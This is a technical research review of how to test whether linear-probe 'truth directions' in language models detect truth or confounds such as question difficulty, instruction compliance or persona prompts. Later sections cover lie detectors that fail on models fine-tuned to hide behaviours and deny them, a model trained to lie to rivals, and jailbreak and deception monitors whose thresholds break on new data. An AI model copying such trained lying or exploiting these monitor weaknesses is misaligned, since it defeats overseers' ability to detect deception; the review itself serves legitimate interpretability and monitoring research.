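Cho and colleagues have done the closest work on truth itself. They searched for the subspace most closely related to whether an answer was correct, and found that probes worked best with between two and eight dimensions. In GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. They leave open what the individual dimensions encode. One could encode difficulty, but their texts came with correct and incorrect answers already supplied, so a probe trained on them was less likely to learn difficulty than one trained on whether the model's own answers were correct.

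## Testing for difficulty and removing its influence

Testing whether a shared component reflects truth or question difficulty requires a measure of difficulty, and the available measures often give different results. The most informative test compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question, since difficulty is identical for both. Several corrections can remove difficulty from the component, but each has a drawback, and none works if difficulty and correctness always vary together in the data.

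### Measuring difficulty

The most direct measure is the model's own failure rate. One samples $K$ answers to a question $q$, sets $c_j$ to 1 if answer $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and computes

$$d(q)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}c_j.$$

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* used 50 answers per question for its smaller models but only five for GPT-OSS, which takes more compute to run. If a model gets a question right half the time, the standard error of its estimated failure rate is 0.07 with 50 answers and 0.22 with five.

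The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts fails 70% of the time if it gets one attempt, but only 17% of the time if it gets five and needs to succeed just once.

A failure rate used to predict whether an answer is correct should exclude that answer, or the label leaks into the prediction. But Bulut points out that excluding it creates an artefact within questions. If nine of ten answers are correct, each correct answer has eight successes among the other nine, while the incorrect one has nine. The success rate of the other answers therefore ranks every incorrect answer above every correct one, and its AUROC within questions is exactly 0. Comparisons within a question should use the same rate for all its answers.

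Human error rates can measure difficulty independently of the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on item response theory, which estimates difficulty from many students' results. These ratings can differ from how hard the problems are for the model. When GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, the rank correlation between human ratings and a probe's predictions of model difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

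*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that probes predicted human ratings of competition problems with a rank correlation of 0.88, but reached only 0.58 for GSM8K ratings based on language models' attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the problem sets differ, and the model-based ratings may simply be noisier. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a linear probe on olympiad problems rated by annotators, and the probe could sort new problems by difficulty from the last token of the prompt.

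The number of steps is easiest to control in synthetic tasks, but it measures complexity rather than difficulty. The model's failure rate is therefore the best default measure of difficulty for a component built from answer-correctness probes. Human ratings and step counts are useful as additional variables.

### Scores before any answer

A quick test is to record activations at the end of each question, before the model answers, and correlate their scores on the component with the failure rate separately for each task. A correlation pooled across tasks may reflect only differences between them. If the correlation within a task is strong, the component responds to something about the question, though not necessarily to its difficulty.

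A weak correlation is not conclusive either, because the component's probes were trained at a different position, and position can matter a lot. In Bulut's reconstruction of an early-reasoning probe, the AUROC across problems was 0.849 after four tokens of reasoning, 0.678 after eight and 0.586 after 16, and it stayed around 0.55 to 0.58 from 32 tokens on. Bulut interprets the early signal as an echo of the prompt that fades as the model writes. The component therefore also needs testing at the position where its probes were trained, although a correlation with difficulty is harder to interpret there because the answer itself may affect the score.

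### What the question alone can predict

A stronger test asks how much the component adds to a prediction based only on the question. One trains a probe on activations from the end of the question, or a classifier on the question's text, to predict the same correctness labels. With $z$ the score from this baseline and $s$ the component's score, one fits

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}=\beta_0+\beta_1z+\beta_2s$$

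and compares its AUROC on held-out questions with and without $s$.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The study probed Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Each question listed some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the hidden states (activations) over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the study excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion.

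On the first 599 questions, the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. But proof depth and prompt length alone reached 0.686. The study therefore generated 1,164 new questions with deeper proofs and fixed the analysis in advance. The new baseline included proof depth, prompt length, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

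| Predictor on the new questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

Adding hidden states improved on the full baseline by 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 equally valid cross-validation splits. The held-out data contained only 59 incorrect answers, so the study calls the result unresolved. When the baseline also included the hidden state at the end of the prompt, the improvement was 0.049, with a narrower interval (0.008 to 0.089).

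An earlier version of this analysis mistakenly used PCA to compress 24,576 hidden-state entries together with a handful of surface features, such as answer length and token confidence. This left the surface features with almost no weight, so the combined probe behaved as if they weren't there. The later version compressed only the hidden states and then added the surface features.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used a wider range of text baselines and controlled for the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. If a benchmark contains only famous older facts and recent events, a probe can predict correctness by detecting whether a question is about a recent event. The paper's 784-question benchmark, ConfabQA, therefore includes 153 questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B answered 33.3% of these correctly, compared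 with 62.2% of the 143 well-known older questions and 19.5% of the 488 recent ones.

One baseline used the words and word pairs in the question. Another used features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. A third added the subject area, and a fourth also added the question's category (well-known, obscure or recent). The category served as a rough difficulty rating, but it was not always accurate. In science, the model answered 42.0% of the recent questions correctly and 28.7% of the older ones. The table gives accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B.

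| Questions | Always guessing the commoner label | Best text baseline | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |

For questions from before the cutoff, the probe was 32 points better than guessing but only 3 points better than the best text baseline. The differences between the probe and the text baselines were all within the variation between cross-validation folds.

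On two existing trivia datasets, the Llama 3.2 3B probe beat the best text baseline by more than the Qwen probe did, with margins of 24.9 points versus 4.4 on PopQA and 21.3 versus 9.6 on TriviaQA. Most of Llama's advantage remained when the study excluded questions that Llama refused to answer.

Llama's result still does not show that the probe detects truth. All the probes use activations from the last token of the prompt, so their scores depend only on the question. They may have learned which questions this particular model can answer, which is a form of difficulty that a text classifier cannot easily infer. A text baseline removes only the difficulty visible in the wording, so a component applied to finished answers should also have to outperform a probe trained on activations from the end of the question.

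### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing several answers to the same question controls for everything about the question, including unmeasured difficulty. A constructed example shows how large the effect of difficulty can be. A model gives ten answers to each of 20 questions. Ten questions are easy, with nine correct answers and one wrong answer each, and ten are hard, with one correct answer and nine wrong answers each. Each answer's score depends only on whether the question is easy.

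There are 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in total, so AUROC compares 10,000 pairs:

- In 8,100 pairs, the correct answer is to an easy question and the wrong answer is to a hard one. The score ranks these correctly.
- In 100 pairs, it is the other way round, and the score ranks them incorrectly.
- In the other 1,800 pairs, both questions are equally difficult. These are ties and count as half.

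The AUROC over all answers is therefore

$$\frac{8{,}100+\tfrac12\times1{,}800}{10{,}000}=0.90.$$

Every answer to a question has the same score, so all 180 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question (nine per question) are ties, and the AUROC within questions is 0.50. These pairs make up only 1.8% of the total. Ranking all of them correctly, with no improvement on the rest, would raise the overall AUROC by only 0.009. The overall AUROC is therefore almost unaffected by whether a component can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

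The looped-model study's probe passed this test on logic questions, although hidden states had added little across questions. The probe succeeded on 74% of 73 held-out pairs from 43 questions (confidence interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and question features. Probes that had not been trained on the questions being scored succeeded on 71% of all 237 available pairs.

Difficulty cannot explain this result, but something other than truth still can. The probe's success depended on which answer committed to a result first, as the previous section described. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens also ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly. The finding also did not clearly extend beyond the logic task and this version of the model. The probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs for another version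 of Ouro, and both intervals included chance.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) applied the test to programs, labelling each by whether it passed its unit tests. They studied diffusion language models, which revise many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. For one of them, DiffuCoder-7B, a difference-in-means probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 within problems, but the model's confidence in its tokens did almost as well, at 0.838.

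To rule out differences in programming style, they also made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". The probe had an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark of these programs and 0.692 on another, which suggests that part of the signal depends on whether the program works. The earlier figure of 0.842 is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the layer using the same scores.

The test needs questions with both correct and incorrect answers, which may be scarce. For a model that answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ answers include both kinds is

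$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, four independent answers will include both correct and incorrect ones 88% of the time at $p=0.5$ but only 19% of the time at $p=0.95$. Miglani and colleagues began one experiment with 120 programming tasks and five attempts at each, and only 19 tasks had mixed results. Confidence intervals should come from resampling questions, since pairs of answers from the same question are not independent of each other.

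### Rebuilding the component from matched data

The next test rebuilds the component from data in which difficulty no longer predicts the label. Within each task, one groups the answers by the question's failure rate and keeps equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in each group, then refits every probe and repeats the decomposition. If the new leading component nearly matches the old one and still separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question, difficulty probably did not create the original component.

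Matching also works as a correction, but it can discard a lot of data. In the example with 20 questions, it would keep ten correct and ten wrong answers to easy questions, and the same for hard ones, leaving 40 of the original 200 answers. Reweighting keeps all 200 but gives each wrong answer to an easy question nine times the weight of a correct one, and does the reverse for hard questions. The result is about as precise as one from 72 equally weighted answers. With either method, the rebuilt component may differ from the original just because it is noisier. A fair comparison would use components built from random subsets of the same effective size.

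Errors in the difficulty measure create a subtler problem. Suppose we have many questions like those in the example, half with a success rate of 90% and half with 10%, but only two answers to each. For each answer, we classify the question as easy if the other answer was correct. In this "easy" group, 99% of the correct answers come from questions that really are easy, but only half of the wrong ones do. A score that detects whether a question is really easy would therefore still have an AUROC of 0.74 in the supposedly matched data. Bulut had a single extra attempt for most DeepSeek-R1 problems, which was enough to demonstrate an effect of difficulty but would be far too little to remove it by matching.

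Some researchers adjust the scores instead of rebuilding the probes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used regression to remove the effects of difficulty, problem source, answer length and several other variables from a probe's log odds. It also compared types of reasoning failure within groups that had similar starting values and reasoning lengths. Regression uses all the data, but a linear adjustment can miss a curved relationship. Grouping doesn't assume a linear relationship, but it leaves few cases in each group.

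### Subtracting each question's mean activation

If there are several answers to each question, one can remove difficulty without measuring it. Let the activation for answer $j$ to question $q$ be

$$h_{qj}=m_q+y_{qj}\,t+\varepsilon_{qj},$$

where $m_q$ contains everything specific to the question, $t$ is the truth direction, $y_{qj}$ is $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for an incorrect one, and $\varepsilon_{qj}$ is noise. Subtracting the average activation of all answers to the question removes $m_q$, including difficulty and topic. Miglani and colleagues did this before computing the difference between passing and failing programs.

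Centring also removes part of the truth signal when a question has unequal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. With nine correct answers out of ten, the average contains $0.8t$. Correct answers end up at $0.2t$ and the wrong one at $-1.8t$. The distance between them is still $2t$, but over all 20 questions in the example, the difference between the centred class means shrinks to $0.72t$. Its direction is unchanged. To keep the full length, one can instead average the differences within questions:

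$$\Delta=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\bar h_q^{+}-\bar h_q^{-}\right),$$

where $\bar h_q^{+}$ and $\bar h_q^{-}$ are the average activations for correct and incorrect answers to question $q$, and $Q$ is the number of mixed questions.

Datasets with a single answer per question can't be centred in this way, because the subtraction leaves nothing. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong provide no comparison between correct and incorrect answers, so the direction comes entirely from questions of intermediate difficulty. The direction may not work for misconceptions that the model repeats every time.

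A direction from centred data is also better suited to ranking answers to one question than to comparing answers across questions. Its score on new, uncentred activations includes $w\cdot m_q$, which can still depend on difficulty. Training doesn't penalise a fitted probe for this dependence, because difficulty doesn't vary in the centred data. Centring also doesn't remove properties that differ between answers to the same question, such as length.

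Centring can still reveal a signal that a pooled probe missed. When Bulut trained a probe on centred activations and tested it on other problems, the average AUROC within problems was 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32. The signal at 32 tokens was weak, but its confidence interval excluded 0.5, the chance level.

### Projecting out a difficulty direction

When each question has only one answer, another option is to estimate a difficulty direction $u$ of length 1 and project it out of every activation, as Ying and colleagues did with truth directions. One then refits the probes on the changed activations and decomposes their weights again. But $u$ may overlap with the truth direction. If the cosine between them is $c$, projecting out $u$ removes a fraction $c^2$ of the truth direction's squared length.

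Correlated labels produce such an overlap even if the model represents truth and difficulty along perpendicular directions. In the 20-question example, let

$$h=y\,t+e\,q+\varepsilon,$$

where $e$ is $+1$ for easy questions and $-1$ for hard ones, $t$ and $q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. Easy questions have mostly correct answers, so the difference between the average activations for easy and hard questions is

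$$2q+1.6t.$$

This vector has a cosine of 0.62 with truth, and projecting it out removes 39% of truth's squared length. The projection also leaves some difficulty behind and reverses its effect. The only direction left in the plane of $t$ and $q$ is $0.78t-0.62q$, along which hard questions score higher. Its AUROC is 0.87 within questions and 0.64 over all answers, while the original truth direction has an AUROC of 0.92 in both cases.

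Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that similar damage can occur even when a probe doesn't need the correlated feature. They assume that the concept being removed has its own features that are enough to classify it perfectly. A maximum-margin probe will still use features of the main task if they help separate the examples closest to its boundary. Projection then mixes the two sets of features, and repeating it can eventually erase both. In experiments on four datasets, stronger correlations led to more damage, until the main classifier was only guessing. These experiments removed concepts such as gender from text classifiers, but the geometric problem is the same for truth and difficulty.

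A better way to estimate $u$ is to compare easy and hard questions separately among correct answers and among incorrect answers, then average the two differences. In the example, this gives exactly $2q$, and projecting it out leaves the truth direction intact. But this method needs enough correct answers to hard questions and wrong answers to easy ones. If the model's own truth and difficulty directions overlap, projecting out even the exact difficulty direction removes part of the truth direction. With a cosine of 0.5 between them, it would remove a quarter of the truth direction's squared length. If some questions have several answers, one can check for damage by comparing the AUROC within questions before and after projection.

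### When difficulty and correctness never separate

All these corrections need some easy questions with wrong answers or hard questions with right ones. If every answer to an easy question is correct and every answer to a hard question is wrong, $y$ and $e$ are always equal, and the activations become

$$h=y\,(t+q)+\varepsilon.$$

The data then determine only the sum $t+q$. Infinitely many pairs of directions have the same sum, so no method can identify which part is truth. Centring has no mixed questions to use, and matching has no correct and incorrect answers of equal difficulty to pair. Regression cannot assign separate effects to two identical variables. The estimated difficulty direction is also $t+q$, so projecting it out removes the whole signal.

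Collecting more answers to the same questions may produce a few exceptions, but not on questions the model always gets wrong. A difficulty direction from another dataset could help if difficulty has the same direction in both datasets, but the original data can't confirm that. Researchers can also write a correct and an incorrect answer to every question and record the model's activations on both. This separates truth from difficulty by design, but the labels then describe the researchers' answers, so they would need a separate test to check whether the resulting direction also applies to the model's own answers.

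## Checking the shared direction on new tasks and by intervention

A direction that passes the tests for difficulty may still separate true from false only on the tasks used to find it. Checking this requires tasks that were not used to find the direction or to make choices such as its layer and sign.

### Holding out a whole family of tasks

Holding out one dataset at a time, as *When Benchmarks Lie* did, is the minimum. For a shared truth direction it is safer to leave out a whole task family, meaning all datasets with a common source, template or type of question. If one trivia dataset stays in the matrix while another serves as the test, the test task is hardly new. A sound procedure has five steps:

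1. Set one family aside, including its unlabelled activations.
2. Choose the layer, token position, penalty and number of components by leaving out each of the remaining families in turn.
3. Compute all means, covariances and components from the remaining families.
4. Use their labels to fix the sign and the threshold.
5. Score the held-out family once, then repeat the procedure for the next family.

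The second step matters because accuracy on the training task is a poor guide to which layer to use, as Poulis and colleagues' early-layer city probes showed. The fourth step prevents a subtler error, using the test labels to choose the sign of an SVD component. That would turn an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, so no direction could score below chance.

Confidence in the average result depends mostly on the number of families, $F$. If the AUROC varies between families with standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and the limited number of questions adds an error $\sigma_q$ to each family's score, the standard error of the average is

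$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_q^2}{F}}.$$

With eight families, $\sigma_f=0.15$ and $\sigma_q=0.02$, this is 0.054. Collecting a hundred times as many questions would reduce it only to 0.053, while eight more families would reduce it to 0.038.

Real variation between datasets can be larger. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes that detect the intent behind prompts on 29 held-out datasets containing 168,440 examples. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 between datasets, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 29 independent datasets would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and the average over eight by about 21. These intervals are approximate because the classifiers for different held-out datasets share most of their training data.

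### What the direction has to beat

An AUROC of 0.8 on a held-out family is impressive only if simpler methods score lower. One baseline is the single probe that transfers best among the remaining families. Choosing it by its score on the held-out family would use that family's labels. Comparing the shared direction with the plain mean of the probes and with a probe trained jointly on the remaining families shows whether the decomposition helps.

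Random combinations of the same probes test whether the particular coefficients matter. In the earlier example of 20 probes with pairwise cosines of 0.1, the mean has a cosine of 0.83 with the common direction. If each coefficient is instead drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine is typically about 0.22. If the coefficients are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it is about 0.79. A leading SVD component that outperforms the zero-centred combinations but not the positive ones therefore captures something the probes share, but so would almost any average with positive weights.

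Another baseline is to ask the model whether a statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that common probes did worse than this in some settings. But the models were often biased towards one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. A fairer comparison would score each statement by the difference between the log probabilities of "true" and "false" and compute the AUROC, which a constant bias towards one word does not affect.

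### Ranking and thresholds

AUROC measures only ranking, but a monitor also needs a threshold that works on new tasks. Suppose true items score 1 on average and false items score −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of zero classifies 84% of items correctly. If a new task raises every score by 2, the AUROC doesn't change, but the same threshold now classifies 84% of the false items as true, and accuracy falls to 58%.

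*Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports shifts of this kind in detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated dataset flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. This was mainly due to the type of prompts used for calibration rather than their small number. For some kinds of attack, detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.85 caught fewer than 20% of attacks at a threshold calibrated on real users' prompts.

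Calibration mistakes can also change a probe's main result. An influential deception probe reportedly detected at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2% of deceptive responses.

### Role-play and spurious correlations

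Held-out tasks are a weak test of the shared direction if truth correlates with the same other properties in all of them. True answers are usually also likely, in line with instructions and consistent with the speaker's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built datasets that separate truth from these properties.

The researchers wrote prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each of three models answered 1,486 yes-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona, which gave 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant, and kept only questions the model answered correctly as an assistant.

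In this original version, every false answer follows a persona prompt, so the label can be predicted from the prompt alone. They therefore made a second version in which the true and false answers follow the same persona prompt. Three more datasets each reverse one correlation. In one, a long series of rewarded wrong answers makes the next wrong answer more likely than the right one. Another describes a character who privately believes something false, without telling the model to express that belief. In the last, only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction. For example, if the instruction is to use square brackets, the two answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

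The table gives AUROCs for linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and Spanish words | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
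| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance in this model. The exception ranked most of the original persona answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.196. Nearly all of these probes depend on compliance, so averaging them would not remove that dependence.

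Adding the questions in the third row fixed the problem. These questions come with a system prompt to give the wrong answer, such as "No" when the correct answer is "Yes", and the training data include both answers, each labeled as factually correct or incorrect. Perfect scores on the compliance test are therefore unsurprising. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contained no personas. But on Gemma 3 27B, the full version of this probe reached only 0.693 for the persona of a wizard from *Harry Potter* when both answers followed the persona prompt.

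These datasets don't cover every property that tends to accompany truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three reversed datasets, but only 0.171 with the same persona prompt. Unfamiliar combinations of prompt and answer don't explain such drops, since this type of probe scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt in Llama.

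### Prompted and trained lying

Cooney and colleagues asked whether detectors that work on instructed lies also work on lies that a model learned in training. Their prompted test contains about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

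For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to have hidden behaviours. One version assumed that the user was female and used this when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only denials that contradicted the model's written reasoning, as evidence that it was lying rather than repeating a learned phrase. They trained the detectors separately for each of the 13 fine-tuned models, and the table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the fractions of lies and honest replies that a detector classifies correctly.

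| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

Both probes retained some ability to rank lies above honest replies. Balanced accuracy alone overstates their failure because Cooney and colleagues set thresholds to flag only 1% of ordinary replies. If scores for lies and honest replies are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 gives a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold, but only 0.54 at a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies.

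Fine-tuning may not have caused all of these drops. When a prompt was used instead to produce the hidden belief about gender, the instruction probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were again near chance in balanced accuracy. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, so its weakness on the fine-tuned versions seems to come from the training. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the selection of examples favoured it.

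None of these detectors combined probes from many truth tasks, so the experiment doesn't directly test a shared direction. But more varied training data didn't help the instruction probe on prompted lies either. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The more varied deception prompts may have only added examples in which deception occurs alongside the same other features.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

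A single direction places every text somewhere between "true" and "false", even when neither label fits. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For each topic they added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

The researchers let three types of binary probe abstain by using conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled examples to decide which labels remain plausible for a given score. They counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one label remained plausible. The probes still confidently classified many invented statements as true or false, so a score far from zero doesn't guarantee that the model has any information about the statement. Probes trained on all three classes did much better, but they may partly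 detect strange words rather than missing knowledge, because invented names look unusual.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood aren't opposite ends of one axis, because their "true" and "false" directions had cosines well above −1. But their training method can produce this result even if there is only one truth axis. Each direction separates one class from the other two together. Let the three class averages be $t$ for true, $-t$ for false and $n$ for neither, with $n$ perpendicular to $t$. With equal classes, the differences in means are

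$$1.5t-0.5n\qquad\text{and}\qquad -1.5t-0.5n.$$

If $n$ is twice as long as $t$, these have a cosine of −0.38, even though true and false statements lie exactly opposite each other. The experiments are good evidence for an additional "neither" signal but much weaker evidence against a common axis for truth and falsehood.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Some ambiguities remain regardless of the number of probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should tell an ally the correct value and a rival the opposite value.

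| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe to detect one gives the same probe as training it to detect the other. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

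Pooling probes from many tasks doesn't help distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for the answer the instruction prescribes. Suppose a researcher trains probes on 50 tasks in which the model always follows an instruction to answer truthfully. Labelling answers by whether they are prescribed, rather than whether they are true, changes none of the labels, so the 50 weight vectors stay the same, and so do their mean, SVD and PCA. If the model always follows an instruction to answer falsely, relabelling reverses every vector, but SVD still returns the same line.

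After reinforcement learning, Gemma-2-9B lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model had stopped representing the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. They also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels.

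Two probes can agree perfectly on ally trials but disagree on rival trials. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe refitted for a new prompt and a probe kept from an earlier prompt were both 100% accurate with allies. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

Separate probes can still be useful if some come from each condition. With truth as the label, an ally probe contains $t+p$ and a rival probe contains $t-p$, where $p$ is the direction for the prescribed answer. Averaging equal numbers of ally and rival probes cancels $p$, as with affirmative and negated statements. This requires labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying.

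The recovered direction may also have a narrow meaning, because the prompt states the secret bit and the probe could be reading a retained copy. When an instructed model instead had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, mixed probes were at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so copying is not the whole explanation. But a mixed direction from the stated-bit game fell as low as 0.282 on the inferred-bit version. Training on both conditions resolved the ambiguity within one task but did not produce a direction that worked on the other.

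### Adding and removing the direction

To find out whether a direction affects the model's output, researchers change the activations and let the model continue. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models choose the language they write in, uses the two standard operations. The first adds a multiple $\alpha v$ of a direction $v$ to the activations, which tests whether a push along $v$ can change the output. The second projects out the activations' variation along $v$, which tests whether the model needs that variation. A change after addition doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, since a large push can have many other effects. If removal has no effect, the model may not use the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

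The usual control is to push the model equally far along a random direction, but one random direction is not enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the events in generated stories, found that a single random direction lowered the frequency of one type of event by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths, though the probe's direction had much larger effects. If a truth direction has to outperform 19 random ones, a direction that is no better than random will pass by chance 1 time in 20.

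Random directions can be too weak a control. If activations vary mainly in 100 of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has only about 2% of its squared length in those dimensions. Random combinations of the same probes are a stricter control because they come from the same training data. The steering test should use questions that weren't used to find the direction. Cho and colleagues fitted a correctness direction on 200 questions and tested it on 617 others, where steering along it had a significant effect. Steering along a random direction changed the result by −0.8 points, and steering along a perpendicular one changed it by −0.3. Neither change was significant.

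An intervention on truth should also leave unrelated outputs mostly alone. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations in both directions just before a statement's last part, and measured changes in the log probability of the correct ending, $\Delta_c$, and of a random ending of the same length, $\Delta_r$. The effect specific to the correct ending is

$$\left(\Delta_c^{+}-\Delta_c^{-}\right)-\left(\Delta_r^{+}-\Delta_r^{-}\right).$$

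This removes any change common to both endings. Their "true" direction had a standardised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for a difference-in-means direction. However, the measure ignores the effect's sign, so even a useless direction would average above zero. A random ending is implausible as well as wrong, so comparing the correct ending with a wrong one of the same type, as Ying and colleagues did in their steering test, better distinguishes truth from plausibility.

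Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled side effects by measuring how much each intervention changed next-word predictions on neutral sentences, and compared directions at equal levels of change. They tested a continuous range of directions,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma$ the covariance within classes. Small $\lambda$ gives something close to LDA, and large $\lambda$ gives the difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, as one would expect from the difference between probe weights and activation patterns.

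The method of combining probes can also affect steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained four probes for conflicts between instructions, such as requests for both JSON and plain text. The mean of the four probes steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct better than a single probe trained on all the data, even though the two directions were similar. The direction that separated the classes best steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. This is encouraging for averaging, but the experiment covered only four conflicts and did not test truth probes.

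A probe can be accurate even if its direction has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a model stores truth along two perpendicular directions, $u$ and $c$, but later layers use only $u$. A probe along $c$ can classify every statement correctly, even though adding or removing $c$ doesn't change the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found a milder version of this in concept probes. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect on the output made steering much more effective, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

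The secret-bit game is a more extreme case. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, the mixed probe read the bit perfectly, but adding its direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the added vector was larger than a typical activation. In an instructed version of the model, the ally-trained direction was the worse truth probe but had more effect on the answers. On rival trials where the bit was 1, it moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% to 52% for the mixed direction.

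Even the stronger effect doesn't show that the model uses a truth signal. Every trial received the same push, so the direction may have favoured the answer "1" regardless of whether it was correct. A better test would check whether the same push makes answers more truthful both when the correct answer is 1 and when it is 0. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested for an effect on correctness itself, using seven ways of choosing the direction, including probe weights and differences in means. None consistently improved success on new questions, although the tests were small. One method raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 held-out tasks.
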